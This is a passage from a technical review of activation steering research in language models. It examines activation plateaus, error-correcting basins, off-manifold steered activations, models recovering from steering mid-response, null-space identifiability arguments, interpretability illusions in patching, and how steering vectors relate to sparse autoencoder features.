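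Real plateaus seem to build up in a similar way. In *Activation Plateaus*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) found that plateaus in GPT-2 Large became flatter, and the boundaries between them sharper, with every layer between the change and the measurement. The plateaus remained when they held the attention outputs constant, but disappeared when they held the feed-forward outputs constant. A version of the model without its usual normalisation gave almost identical curves, which suggests that plateaus don't depend on normalisation, the mechanism that limits very strong steering. However, that version was a fine-tuned copy of the original and may have learned to replace whatever normalisation had contributed.

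Janiak and colleagues also found that plateaus develop during training. Randomly initialised models gave nearly straight curves, and the jumps became sharper with more training and in larger models. They reported Gemma as an exception, although later researchers found plateaus in Gemma 2 9B.

This seems to conflict with Xu and colleagues' finding that log-odds change in proportion to the steering strength when the strength is small. The choice of layer probably explains part of the apparent conflict. Xu and colleagues steered Gemma 2 9B at layer 20, about halfway through, which leaves fewer layers to flatten the effect than steering after the first layer or two. They also measured a single log-odds, which can change while the activation as a whole hardly moves. Plateaus may also be narrower in the directions of real concepts.

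### Sensitivity to concept directions

Superposition gives a theoretical reason to expect narrower plateaus in those directions. Each active concept also produces small readings on many others. To compute with these concepts, the network has to suppress the accidental readings while still responding to real ones. It should therefore be more sensitive to a push along one concept's direction than to an equally large push spread over several.

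Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested this prediction. They took 30 activations from short pieces of web text, usually at an early layer, and rotated each one without changing its length:

h(θ) = cos(θ) h + sin(θ) ‖h‖ d

Here d is a direction of length one, perpendicular to h. They increased the angle θ until the activation near the end of the network had changed by more than a set threshold, and called this the plateau-breaking angle. They did this for two directions separately, which gave angles θ₁ and θ₂, and then for mixtures cos(φ) d₁ + sin(φ) d₂. To the resulting angles θ(φ) they fitted

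(sin θ(φ) cos φ / sin θ₁)ᵖ + (sin θ(φ) sin φ / sin θ₂)ᵖ = 1

The exponent p describes how mixtures compare with the original directions. Suppose each direction alone breaks the plateau at 17.5°. If p = 2, an equal mixture also breaks it at 17.5°, so the original directions are no more effective than the mixture. If p is above 2, the mixture needs a larger angle, approaching about 25° as p grows.

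| Type of direction | Mean p | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means for a concept | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 |
| Chosen for its large effect on later layers | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 |
| Difference of means for randomly paired texts | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 |
| Greatest variation in the activations | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 |

These figures are for Gemma 2 9B. The concepts included gender, wealth, verb tense, and natural and programming languages. The concept vectors had a median p of 2.30, and the mean was also above 2 in five other models from different families. Vectors from randomly paired texts are the best control because they come from the same averaging procedure and lack only the shared concept. Rotating the concept vectors towards random directions steadily lowered p from about 2.4 to 2.0.

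With p = 2.3, though, an equal mixture breaks the plateau at about 18.3° instead of 17.5°, so it needs only about 5% more force, a small but consistent difference.

One reason may be that the concept vectors only approximate the network's own directions. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested this in a two-layer toy network that removes noise from its input and has 4 to 16 times as many features as neurons. They knew the network's true feature directions, and p along these was between 3 and 3.4. For directions with a cosine of about 0.8 to the true ones, p fell to between 2.3 and 2.6, close to the values for language models. The toy network differs too much from a language model to show that the true p in language models is above 3, but the result does show that the method can detect real features.

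These results support some concept vectors because the test measures how strongly the network responds to a direction on unrelated text, not whether the concept appears in the output. A lenient judge or a vector that only adds exclamation marks could therefore explain successful steering, but not this result. If difference-of-means vectors were arbitrary directions that happened to push the output the right way, there would be little reason to expect the network to respond more strongly to them than to their mixtures.

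The evidence is weaker for any particular vector, because each p describes a pair of directions and p varies from pair to pair. A high p also doesn't show whether the label on a vector is right. In preliminary work, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim searched for directions with the highest p and found some that didn't otherwise behave like features. They regard a p above 2 as necessary for a feature but not sufficient.

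The plateaus may have another cause, such as a general robustness that the network learned in training. Even so, they complicate a common control, which compares the effect of a concept vector with that of a random vector of the same length. The random vector may have little effect because the activation is still on its plateau. A larger effect from the concept vector therefore shows that the network is more sensitive to it, but not that the network uses it to represent the concept.

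### Basins

If small changes fade as they pass through the layers, activations should tend to collect in certain regions. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues, 2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, gives evidence for this. The researchers rotated activations through a full circle, passed every point through several layers, and measured how far the result moved for each small change in angle. Where the result moved little, the layers were pulling nearby activations together. The researchers call such a region a basin when the result moves faster on either side of it.

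In Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B, pairs of activations from real text typically lay in separate basins with a barrier between them. Pairs of artificial activations with the same average and covariances as the real ones usually shared a basin. The artificial activations also often became shorter as they passed through a layer, while real ones usually grew. After several more layers, the artificial activations grew at nearly the same rate as real ones, which the researchers interpret as the network moving them into more natural regions.

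Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) found something similar in an older model in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*. Unlike real activations, those assembled from sparse autoencoder directions had no plateaus around them. Matching the statistics of natural activations, or combining plausible features, is therefore not enough to make the network respond as it would to a natural activation.

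On this account, steering works when it moves an activation from one basin to another. Finlayson and colleagues asked Llama 3 8B Instruct why the sky is blue and steered only the first token of its answer into a refusal basin. The model refused, and the activations at the following tokens mostly stayed in the refusal basin without further steering. This fits the account, but a model that has begun a refusal would probably continue it anyway, because the tokens it has already written are part of its input.

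Their language-switching experiment is a better test. They subtracted the average activation on English Wikipedia articles from the average on Chinese ones and steered English text with the difference. One method used a single strength for every activation, tuned on 1,000 activations. The other chose a strength for each activation to move it to the lowest point of the neighbouring basin. The table shows how often the model's most likely next token was Chinese.

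| How the strength was chosen | English Wikipedia | Other English web text |
|---|---|---|
| Full difference between the averages | 59.2% | 58.6% |
| One tuned strength | 68.1% | 74.8% |
| Separately for each activation, from the basins | 69.1% | 77.9% |
| Separately for each activation, from the results | 79.1% | 82.4% |

Choosing the steering strength from the basins, without looking at the output, worked better than tuning a single strength on the output. This is evidence that the basins matter to the computation, though the gain was only 1 to 3 percentage points. Languages are also unusually distinct from one another, and basins may be harder to find for a concept like optimism, which comes in degrees.

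Overshooting a basin could also explain why steering sometimes becomes less effective at higher strengths, since an activation pushed past the target region may end up somewhere the later layers handle badly. Xu and colleagues also measured the combined probability of their two matched answers, one for the concept and one against it, to estimate whether the model could still do the task. This probability was highest near zero strength and fell as steering became stronger in either direction. The measure is crude because the probability would also fall if the model switched to a good answer with different wording.

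### Activations that no prompt produces

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that steering almost always produces an activation that no prompt could produce. A model with a limited context window can receive only a finite number of prompts, so its natural activations are isolated points in a continuous space. Adding a fixed vector to one of these points will almost never produce another exactly. The proof covers difference-of-means vectors and assumes smooth activation functions. Even if someone designs a vector to produce an exact match at one token, the match almost surely fails at the next.

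The researchers also looked for prompts that would produce the steered activations in three models, both by working backwards from the activations and by adding examples of the desired behaviour to the prompt. Neither method found a match. They conclude that successful steering doesn't show that a user could get the same behaviour with a prompt, which matters when using steering to judge how easily a model's safety training can be bypassed.

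However, causal validity does not require a steered activation to exactly match one produced by a prompt. Adding a vector a billionth as long as the activation would also produce a point that matches no prompt, but that would not be a reason to doubt the intervention. Its validity depends on whether the later layers handle the steered activation in the same way as natural ones.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give an example where they do not. With "joyful" and "neutral" as labels for their two classes, the network has four inputs and three hidden units:

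r₁ = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

r₂ = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)

r₃ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The network classifies a text as joyful if r₁ + r₂ + r₃ is above zero. There are two joyful texts and two neutral ones, and the difference of means is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

| Text | Activation | r₁ | r₂ | r₃ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joyful A | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Joyful B | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
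| Neutral C | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Neutral D | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C after steering | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| D after steering | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Steering makes the network classify both neutral texts as joyful, so the vector passes the usual test. But for text C, steering works only through r₃, which is zero for every natural text. The network doesn't classify the average of the two joyful activations, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), as joyful, because all three units are zero there. Difference of means avoided the unused part of the simple network y = h₁ + h₂, but it doesn't do so in every network.

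Grant and colleagues also describe changes that appear harmless in one context but alter behaviour in another. An activated hidden unit may have too little effect to change the answer on the test prompts, but enough to change it when the prompt also favours the new answer. Testing on a small set of prompts could easily miss this.

Some departures from natural activations are harmless. If the next layer multiplies the activation h by a matrix M, adding a vector δ with Mδ = 0 does not affect that computation, because M(h + δ) = Mh. Departures also matter much less for a claim that a vector can control the model's output than for a claim about which units the model uses without steering.

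In real models, Grant and colleagues found that edited activations differed measurably from natural ones with all three methods they examined: adding a mean difference, replacing activations with sparse autoencoder reconstructions, and swapping learned parts of activations between texts. They stress that these differences don't invalidate the methods. For the swapping method, they added a training penalty that pulls each edited activation towards the average of natural activations with the intended values. In a 7-billion-parameter model based on Llama, a small penalty made the edited activations more natural without reducing the intervention's accuracy. The penalty reduces the risk of activating an unused pathway but can't eliminate it.

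Another remedy is to steer along a curve instead of a straight line, as in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. On questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, steering along the curve kept the model's output probabilities close to those it gives without steering, while steering along a straight line produced unnatural combinations of probabilities. The curve gives better evidence about the model's normal computation, but researchers need enough natural examples to fit it.

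### Returning to the topic while still steered

The limits described so far act between the steered layer and the next token. A model's earlier output is also part of its input, which gives it another way to recover. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked models to explain things like how to calculate a probability, while steering them towards an unrelated sparse autoencoder feature. In one case, Llama 3.3 70B began by describing standing, sitting and lying positions. It then wrote that it had made a mistake and gave a mostly relevant explanation of probability, although the steering continued throughout.

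Another language model split each response into attempts wherever it found an explicit restart, and scored each attempt from 0 to 100. Llama 3.3 70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 steered responses and improved in 3.8%. The improvement rate was below 1% for the four smaller models, from the Llama and Gemma families. None of the 7,892 responses without steering contained a restart. Vectors made from Wikipedia articles instead of autoencoder features gave a similar improvement rate in the large model, 3.6%, so the effect isn't specific to autoencoders.

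Reading off-topic text is enough to make the model restart, so restarts under steering may not require it to detect interference with its activations. In one control, McKenzie and colleagues gave the beginnings of the off-topic responses to the same model without steering it. The unsteered model restarted in 7.0 to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2 to 3% with steering, and about 95% of its corrections succeeded, compared with about 50% with steering. Steering therefore makes restarts rarer and less successful.

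The researchers also tested whether the model stays on topic after a restart only because it has recent relevant text to continue. On a separate relevance score, steered responses with no such text averaged 8.7. When the researchers supplied a relevant passage as long as the model's own correction, the steered continuation averaged 30.4. The model's actual text after a restart averaged 54.5. They conclude that recent relevant text explains only about half of the improvement.

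The comparison may overstate the remainder because it uses only episodes in which the correction had succeeded. This selects for good text from the model but not for good continuations of the supplied passages.

There is also some evidence that internal features contribute to restarts. McKenzie and colleagues found 26 autoencoder features that responded differently to relevant and irrelevant answers. Setting them to zero lowered the rate of successful recoveries from 3.8% to 2.8%, whereas the rate was 4.2% when random features with similar activity were set to zero. On 20 new prompts, the reduction was 30 to 45%. The features are a mixed group, and the researchers don't claim to have found a dedicated monitoring mechanism.

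Explicit recoveries are too rare to explain most weak steering results. But the measure counts only recoveries that include a phrase like "wait, that's not right", and the rate depends heavily on the prompt. Instructing the model to stop and get back on track when it went off topic raised successful recoveries to 14.8%. Recoveries were most common at intermediate strengths, because weaker steering rarely pushed the model off topic and stronger steering left it incoherent. If the model recovers partway through a response, a score for the whole response could show a weak effect even if the vector strongly changed the first few sentences.

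### Interpreting a flat response

When adding a vector hardly changes the output, the model may not use that direction. The vector may also have been too small to move the activation off a plateau, a region where the output barely changes, or later computation may have corrected the change. The last two explanations overlap, since a plateau exists because later layers absorb small changes, but they call for different measurements.

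If the push was too weak, a stronger one should produce a fairly sudden effect while the text is still coherent. In the toy example with four layers, a push to 0.3 has almost no effect and a push to 0.6 has nearly the full effect. A researcher who tried only 0.3 would wrongly dismiss the direction. Reporting the angle by which steering turned the activations helps, because the same α can be a large push for one token and a tiny one for another.

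If later layers corrected the change, it should be visible just after the steered layer and then fade, as in the toy example, where a change of 0.3 shrinks to 0.22, then 0.12 and finally 0.005. If the correction happened through the generated text instead, the effect should appear in the first tokens and disappear in later ones. Neither pattern means that the direction is irrelevant, because a model could use it constantly and still correct an artificial change, especially if the rest of the activation is inconsistent with the concept.

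If a model doesn't use a direction, steering along it should have no more effect than steering along a random one, at any strength that leaves the text coherent. Even when a test finds this, the result applies only to the prompts and outputs tested. For example, adding a "harmful request" vector might not change how the model writes a cooking recipe, but the vector might still determine whether the model refuses to explain how to make a poison.

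Normalisation explains why a curve flattens only at very high strengths if the logits there are close to W · LN(v) and hardly vary with the prompt. In that case, the informative part of the curve is at lower strengths.

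## Whether one direction corresponds to one concept

Calling v "the joy direction" implies that no other direction has the same effect and that v has no other effect. Recent papers dispute both claims, some arguing that a great many vectors have the same effect on the output and others that a single direction can have several unrelated effects.

### The null-space argument

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that steering can never identify a single correct vector. Their proof uses the Jacobian J, a matrix of partial derivatives that describes how much each logit changes when an entry of the activation changes slightly.

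1. For a prompt x and a small steering strength α, steering with v changes the logits by about αJ(x)v.
2. A matrix can turn some nonzero vectors into zero. These vectors make up its null space, which has d − r dimensions, where d is the number of entries in the activation and r is the rank of J, the number of independent ways in which the activation can change the logits.
3. If v₀ is in the null space, then J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv, so v + v₀ changes the logits exactly as v does.
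4. The same holds for v + βv₀ with any β, so infinitely many vectors have the same effect, and no measurement of the output can tell them apart.

For example, if the logits depend only on the first two of an activation's three entries, steering with (1, 2, 0) or (1, 2, 7) produces the same logits, although the cosine similarity between the two vectors is only 0.30.

The algebra is correct, but the equivalent vectors all share the same active part. In the example, each begins with (1, 2), and (0, 0, 7) has no effect on its own. The argument therefore shows that a steering vector can contain a component that has no effect, but it doesn't show that an unrelated direction could replace the vector.

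It is also unclear how many directions have no effect on the logits. A vocabulary has far more tokens than an activation has entries, so J could have full rank, and then its null space would contain only the zero vector. The final normalisation does create one such direction, because changing only the length of the last activation leaves the logits unchanged. To argue for more, Venkatesh and Kurapath rely on the effective rank, which ignores directions with small effects.

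Their appendix gives an effective rank of 57 to 63 for Llama 3.1 8B, whose activations have 4,096 entries, and 116 to 139 for Qwen 2.5 3B, whose activations have 2,048. The paper reports that this leaves about 94% and 86% of the space empty, but its own formula gives about 98% and 93% or more. The researchers calculated these ranks by collecting activations on 200 prompts and counting the directions along which they varied, not from the Jacobian. With one activation per prompt, 200 activations can vary in at most 199 directions, so at least 95% of Llama's dimensions would have looked empty regardless of what the later layers did with them.

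A direction along which natural activations never vary can still affect the output. In the three-unit network of Makelov and colleagues, the output is y = 2h₂ + h₃, so h₂ has the largest weight even though it is always zero on natural inputs. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they didn't verify that the two kinds of null space, directions along which activations don't vary and directions that don't affect the output, coincide.

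The null space also changes with the prompt, because J(x) does. Suppose that on one prompt the logits depend only on h₁, and on another only on h₂. Adding (0, 5) to the steering vector then changes the logits only on the second prompt. For a vector to have no effect on any prompt, it must be in the null space of every Jacobian, and each new prompt can only shrink the set of vectors that qualify. The appendix notes this but assumes that all prompts share a large null space. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that assumption. It argues that two vectors at similar angles to a concept's direction can differ in how well they steer, because the perpendicular part also has an effect, which varies with the input.

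Finally, the proof is local. Venkatesh and Kurapath say that the error grows with α² and is negligible at the strengths they used, up to 3. But on an activation plateau, a small derivative doesn't reliably predict the effect of a larger push. The toy layer 3t² − 2t³ has a Jacobian of zero at t = 0, yet a push from t = 0 to t = 1 raises its output from 0 to 1.

### Adding a perpendicular vector

Venkatesh and Kurapath then steered the middle layers of the same two models towards formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. For each trait they took a difference of means over 50 pairs of prompts, such as a request for a professional email about quarterly performance and one for a text to a friend about the quarter. They used existing classifiers to score the outputs for the trait from 0 to 1.

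The main test used 100 new prompts to compare steering with v to steering with v plus a random perpendicular vector of length one. The measure was Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. By convention, a d below 0.2 is negligible. With ten random vectors per trait, d averaged 0.119 in Llama and 0.131 in Qwen.

These differences are small, but the added vector may have been small too. If v had a length of 10, adding a perpendicular vector of length 1 would turn it by less than 6° (a cosine similarity of 0.995). The test would then compare v with almost the same vector. The paper doesn't give the length of v in this test.

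Equivalence also means little unless v had a clear effect, because two vectors with no effect would also give the same scores. Venkatesh and Kurapath write that their vectors reliably shift behaviour, and they plot the trait scores at several strengths, but they give no effect size for steering compared with not steering. Another of their results suggests that some effects were weak. They compared each difference of means with the first principal component, the direction along which the activations vary most. For sentiment in Llama, the two vectors had a cosine of −0.54 but gave similar scores (d = 0.19). They take this as striking evidence of equivalence, but a simpler explanation is that neither vector moved sentiment much, because vectors that point in partly opposite directions should otherwise push it in partly opposite directions.

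Some differences were not negligible. When the researchers tested 50 random directions one at a time, the average d was above 0.2 in three of the ten combinations of trait and model. In a test across different kinds of prompt, it reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness. The researchers attribute this to the higher variance of the classifier scores for these traits, but d divides by the standard deviation, so higher variance alone would make d smaller.

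In a more informative test, reported in an appendix, the researchers made the perpendicular vector as long as v and measured how far the logits moved. A vector in the null space would not move them at all. For formality in Llama, v moved the logits by 119, and the perpendicular vector moved them a further 64. Across all ten combinations, the perpendicular vector moved the logits 0.54 to 1.05 times as far as v did.

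Venkatesh and Kurapath instead emphasise that adding the perpendicular vector changed the logits only 0.47 to 0.73 times as much as replacing v with a random vector of the same length. But a replacement removes the effect of v as well as adding a new one. If the two effects are unrelated, they should combine by Pythagoras' theorem, which for formality in Llama gives √(119² + 64²) ≈ 135. The measured value was 137, and the formula is accurate to within 15% in all ten cases. The perpendicular vectors therefore behaved much like other random vectors.

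The paper also proposes that a random vector may change many logits without consistently making the text more formal. This explanation is plausible and fits these numbers better than a null space does, but it counts in favour of v. If adding v makes text more formal and adding a random vector doesn't, v has passed the usual random-vector control.

### Different directions for the same behaviour

Better evidence against each concept having a single direction comes from dissimilar vectors that produce the same behavior. In 2024 jacob g w, a writer on the forum LessWrong, reported more than 800 perpendicular vectors that each made a language model write code.

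Perpendicular vectors can change an output through the same direction. If an output depends on h₁ + h₂, then (1, 0) and (0, 1) both raise it, because each has a cosine of 0.71 with (1, 1). If 800 perpendicular vectors all had the same cosine with one direction, that cosine could be at most 0.035. Each vector would then have little effect for its length, but a long enough one would still change the output.

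This explanation seems to make a wrong prediction. The average of several such vectors has the same component along the shared direction as each of them, so in a linear network it should steer just as well. The follow-up discussion, *The result of averaging the first 20 generated orthogonal vectors*, reports that the averages mostly produced refusals, much like vectors scaled to a length of 7. The average of 20 perpendicular vectors of equal length is 22% as long as each of them, so the averages were probably too short to cross some threshold. If so, the vectors may really be separate ways of triggering the behaviour, although this gives little evidence about which of them, if any, the model uses when it writes code unprompted.

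The same problem arises with vectors derived from ordinary activations. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opielka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) studied function vectors, which summarise a task a model has learned from examples in its prompt and can make the model perform it. They found that vectors for the same concept were nearly perpendicular when one came from open-ended questions and the other from multiple-choice questions.

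They also built vectors from a separately chosen set of attention heads, to find a more stable representation of the concept. To compare the two kinds of vector, they wrote prompts with three examples of one concept and two of English–French translation, and steered the model towards the first concept. The new vectors carried over better between formats but raised the probability of the right answer less. So a model may have one direction that tracks a concept in every format and other, format-specific directions that do more to produce the answer. Which direction counts as the concept's would then depend on whether the goal is to detect the concept or to change the output.

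### One direction with several effects

Hewitt's four-task vector, cited earlier as evidence against linearity, also challenges the idea that each direction corresponds to only one concept. Hewitt used gradient descent to find a single direction v and four strengths α₁ to α₄, such that adding αᵢv steered a language model towards task i and not towards the other three. One of the tasks was to write responses with negative sentiment. If the vector's length simply set a concept's intensity, increasing the strength should have produced more of the same task rather than a different one.

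In the second experiment, Hewitt trained two vectors that each steer well for their own task, but whose sum steers for an unrelated third task. If combining concepts meant adding their vectors, the sum should have steered for both original tasks.

Neither result requires an exotic network. Three ReLU units are enough to reproduce the second:

| Steering vector | A = ReLU(h₁ − h₂) | B = ReLU(h₂ − h₁) | C = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 1) |
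|---|---|---|---|
| v₁ = (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| v₂ = (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| v₁ + v₂ = (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

When the starting activation is zero, adding v₁ produces only task A, adding v₂ produces only task B, and adding both produces only task C. The effect also depends on steering strength, since adding 2v₁ produces both A and C.

One objection to these gradient-trained vectors is that they are unnatural, because gradient descent can adjust thousands of numbers to produce the target behaviour and needs to find only one vector that works. Hewitt anticipates this objection and sees no reason to regard differences of means or autoencoder directions as more natural. An average of activations in a high-dimensional space is also an odd object, and gradient-trained vectors steer better with less damage to the text. To defend the objection, one would have to define naturalness formally and show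 that the definition excludes the counterexamples.

That demand is reasonable, but better steering doesn't make a vector more natural. The linear representation hypothesis describes how a network represents concepts without steering. In the table, if h₁ + h₂ never exceeds 1 on ordinary inputs, C never turns on for those inputs, so the effect of v₁ + v₂ doesn't show what the network normally represents.

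A direction could count as natural if ordinary text ever moves activations that far along it. Another possible test is the sensitivity test of Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, in which concept directions broke activation plateaus slightly more easily than their mixtures did. Hewitt's vectors might pass both tests, and the objection would then fail.

Hewitt also cites an example to which the objection does not apply. Csordás and colleagues (2024) trained recurrent networks to repeat sequences and found that the networks had learned onion-like, nonlinear representations of position. The nonlinearity arose from ordinary training rather than from a search for a counterexample, though these networks are quite unlike large language models.

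Hewitt's experiments don't show how common it is for a direction to produce different behaviours at different strengths, and Hewitt accepts that some directions may be truly linear. A joy vector that produces more joy at each of several strengths, and less when subtracted, is still better evidence for a linear representation than one tested at a single strength. But the experiments undermine the inference that a vector represents a concept because it produces the matching behaviour at one strength. If a vector produces negative sentiment at one strength and three other behaviours at other strengths, there is no good reason to name it after any of the four.

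Vectors can also have unintended effects that nobody designed into them. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2026) studied features from methods such as sparse autoencoders, using concepts known in advance. Each feature typically responded to only one concept, while each concept was spread over many features. Steering one feature still often changed several concepts, even in idealised settings, although the features hardly interacted. A feature that responds to only one concept can therefore change others when steered, and tests of what activates it won't reveal this.

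### Patching through an unused path

An intervention can also have the intended effect through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use. Makelov and colleagues used their toy network to show how patching along a direction can change the output through a unit that is normally inactive. They found what appears to be the same effect in GPT-2 Small, using sentences that name two people and then repeat one of the names. For example, after a clause about Mary and John going shopping, the text continues "John gave a bottle of milk to", which the model should complete with "Mary".

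Wang and colleagues (2023) had earlier traced how the model picks the name that was not repeated. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and later heads use that signal to copy the other name. The feed-forward network in layer 8 seemed to contribute almost nothing.

Makelov and colleagues then used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction by gradient descent so that swapping its value between two prompts changes the answer as intended. They searched in the hidden layer of that feed-forward network and in the residual stream. The table shows how much each swap reduced the logit difference between the right name and the wrong one, and how often it gave the wrong name the higher logit. A reduction above 100% means the wrong name had the higher logit on average.

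| What they swapped | Reduction in logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole feed-forward hidden layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in that layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Active part of that direction | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Active part of that direction | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The hidden layer has 3,072 numbers, and a matrix maps them to the 768 numbers that the layer adds to the residual stream. The matrix therefore has a null space of at least 2,304 dimensions, and changing the hidden layer along any direction in that space has no effect. This null space is exact and the same for every prompt, unlike the one that Venkatesh and Kurapath assume.

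As in the toy network, the learned direction has two parts. One differs between the two prompts but lies in this null space, so it can't affect the output. The other part is active, meaning it can affect the output, but it hardly differs between the prompts. Removing the null part eliminates most of the direction's effect. The direction in the residual stream keeps most of its effect after the same removal, which is why Makelov and colleagues regard it as a faithful representation.

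"Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?" shows that, in factual recall, patching along one direction is roughly equivalent to a small edit of the model's weights. This may explain why earlier researchers could edit a fact successfully in layers that don't seem to store it. The edit could create a new path to the answer instead of changing the old one.

### The reply to Makelov and colleagues

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), whose group includes the developers of distributed alignment search, reject the word "illusion". They argue that natural activations usually vary in null directions as well as active ones, so even a faithful direction will normally have a component in the null space. In their view, such a component simply reflects the network's geometry.

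They illustrate this with the toy network, where h = (x, 0, x) and y = 2h₂ + h₃. Makelov and colleagues treat (0, 0, 1) as the faithful direction. Its active part is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with only this part from x = 5 into x = 1 raises the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5. The faithful direction keeps 20% of its effect, so it would count as illusory under the test.

This counterexample depends on leaving the active part shorter than length one, but Makelov and colleagues define patching for directions of length one. Rescaled to that length, the active part is about (0, 0.89, 0.45), and patching along it changes the activation from (1, 0, 1) to (1, 1.6, 1.8), which gives y = 2 × 1.6 + 1.8 = 5. The faithful direction then passes the test, but the illusory direction also passes, because this network has a single output and so every active part points along (0, 2, 1). The toy network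 is too simple for the test to distinguish the two directions, so it neither supports nor refutes the test.

A second objection is that the feed-forward direction flipped only 4.2% of answers. Wu, Geiger and colleagues usually see much higher rates, such as 85% in a study of the Alpaca model, and interpret 4% as a failure to find anything. They add that the logit measure can be misleading because a fall in probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 counts as a 50% reduction even if no answer changes.

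That is true of a prompt on which the model is nearly undecided, but here the average logit difference was about 3.5, or odds of 33 to 1. Removing 46.7% of that difference lowers the odds to about 6.5 to 1. The model still gives the same answer, so counting flipped answers hides this substantial change, just as a saturated probability would. Makelov and colleagues similarly note that three components with effects of this size would together change the answer.

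The two groups agree on most of the measurements. Wu, Geiger and colleagues ran their own search and found flip rates of 70% in the residual stream after layer 8, 48% at the output of layer 8's attention, and 4% in the feed-forward hidden layer. The attention result supports the earlier account of where the position signal comes from.

They disagree about how to interpret the feed-forward direction. Swapping the whole hidden layer had an effect of −8%, so if the learned direction contributes about 47%, the rest must contribute roughly −55%. The layer may carry the signal twice with opposite signs, just as x − x + x is a roundabout way of computing x. Makelov and colleagues consider this possible but unlikely, because the same cancellation would have to occur in almost every feed-forward layer between two components that exchange a feature. Either way, the layer as a whole doesn't deliver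 the signal in the unpatched model. The learned direction gives some control over the answer, but the model doesn't normally use it to transmit the position of the names.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues are more convincing about the factual recall experiment. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. A direction could do well on this test just by making the model return one memorised answer. Many directions could probably have that effect, so researchers should train on many examples and test on others.

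Steering is, if anything, more exposed to this problem than patching. Patching depends on some difference between two natural prompts, whereas steering adds the active part of v directly, even if that part never varies in ordinary text. However, most concept vectors are in the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues expect fewer illusions.

### Looking for matching features

If a steering vector represents a concept, one might expect it to contain the sparse autoencoder feature for that concept. Shukla tested this in *Behavior Is Not Representation* (ICML 2026 workshop) with 950 concepts, four steering methods and five layers of Gemma 2 2B. The concepts came from AXBENCH and a set about security. Shukla decomposed each vector into features and checked whether the matching one was among the top 20.

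Concept vectors almost never matched the autoencoder features for their concepts. The recovery rate was at most 0.4%, equivalent to about four of 950 concepts, and none of the 20 combinations of method and layer did significantly better than chance. For an autoencoder with 16,384 features, 20 random picks would include the right one about 0.12% of the time. Vectors from analytical methods aligned with some features, mostly those for formatting and syntax. Gradient-trained vectors steered best and were nearly perpendicular to the features for their concepts.

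Such a result could reflect a problem with the vectors or with the autoencoders. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, give reason to suspect the autoencoders. They decomposed a corrigibility vector from layer 14 of the same model, Gemma 2 2B, and compared it with a vector of zeros. Four of the five strongest features were the same for both. The top feature had a value of 95 for the corrigibility vector and 89 for the zero vector, so nearly all of its value came from the encoder's bias rather than the corrigibility vector.

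Natural activations contain components that are present whatever the text is about, and the encoder's biases cancel them. Subtracting one average activation from another removes those components. The biases then have nothing to cancel, and making the vector longer doesn't restore the missing components.

The second problem is that autoencoder feature activations can't be negative, while a difference between two groups of texts usually includes concepts that became weaker. Of the features active on either group of corrigibility prompts, 51.2% were more active on the prompts without the behaviour. The decomposition sets these to zero and can include an unrelated feature in their place. For example, one feature that responded to the prompts without the behaviour had a cosine of −0.82 with another that rarely responded to either group, so the decomposition wrongly included the second as part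 of the vector.

These problems could easily hide a matching feature if the test passes vectors through the encoder. They don't explain why gradient-trained vectors are nearly perpendicular to the features, since a cosine doesn't involve the encoder's bias. But a vector can still be related to a concept when its cosine with each feature is low. If a concept were spread equally over 100 perpendicular features, its vector would have a cosine of only 0.1 with each. Arad and colleagues found that few features both detect a concept well and steer well, so there may be little reason to expect a good steering vector to align with the feature that shares its label.

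Spreading can't explain the whole result. With 100 equal features, the matching one would be in the top 20 about a fifth of the time, far more often than 0.4%. The formatting features are also a problem for difference-of-means vectors, because they suggest that the two groups of texts differed in layout as well as in the concept.

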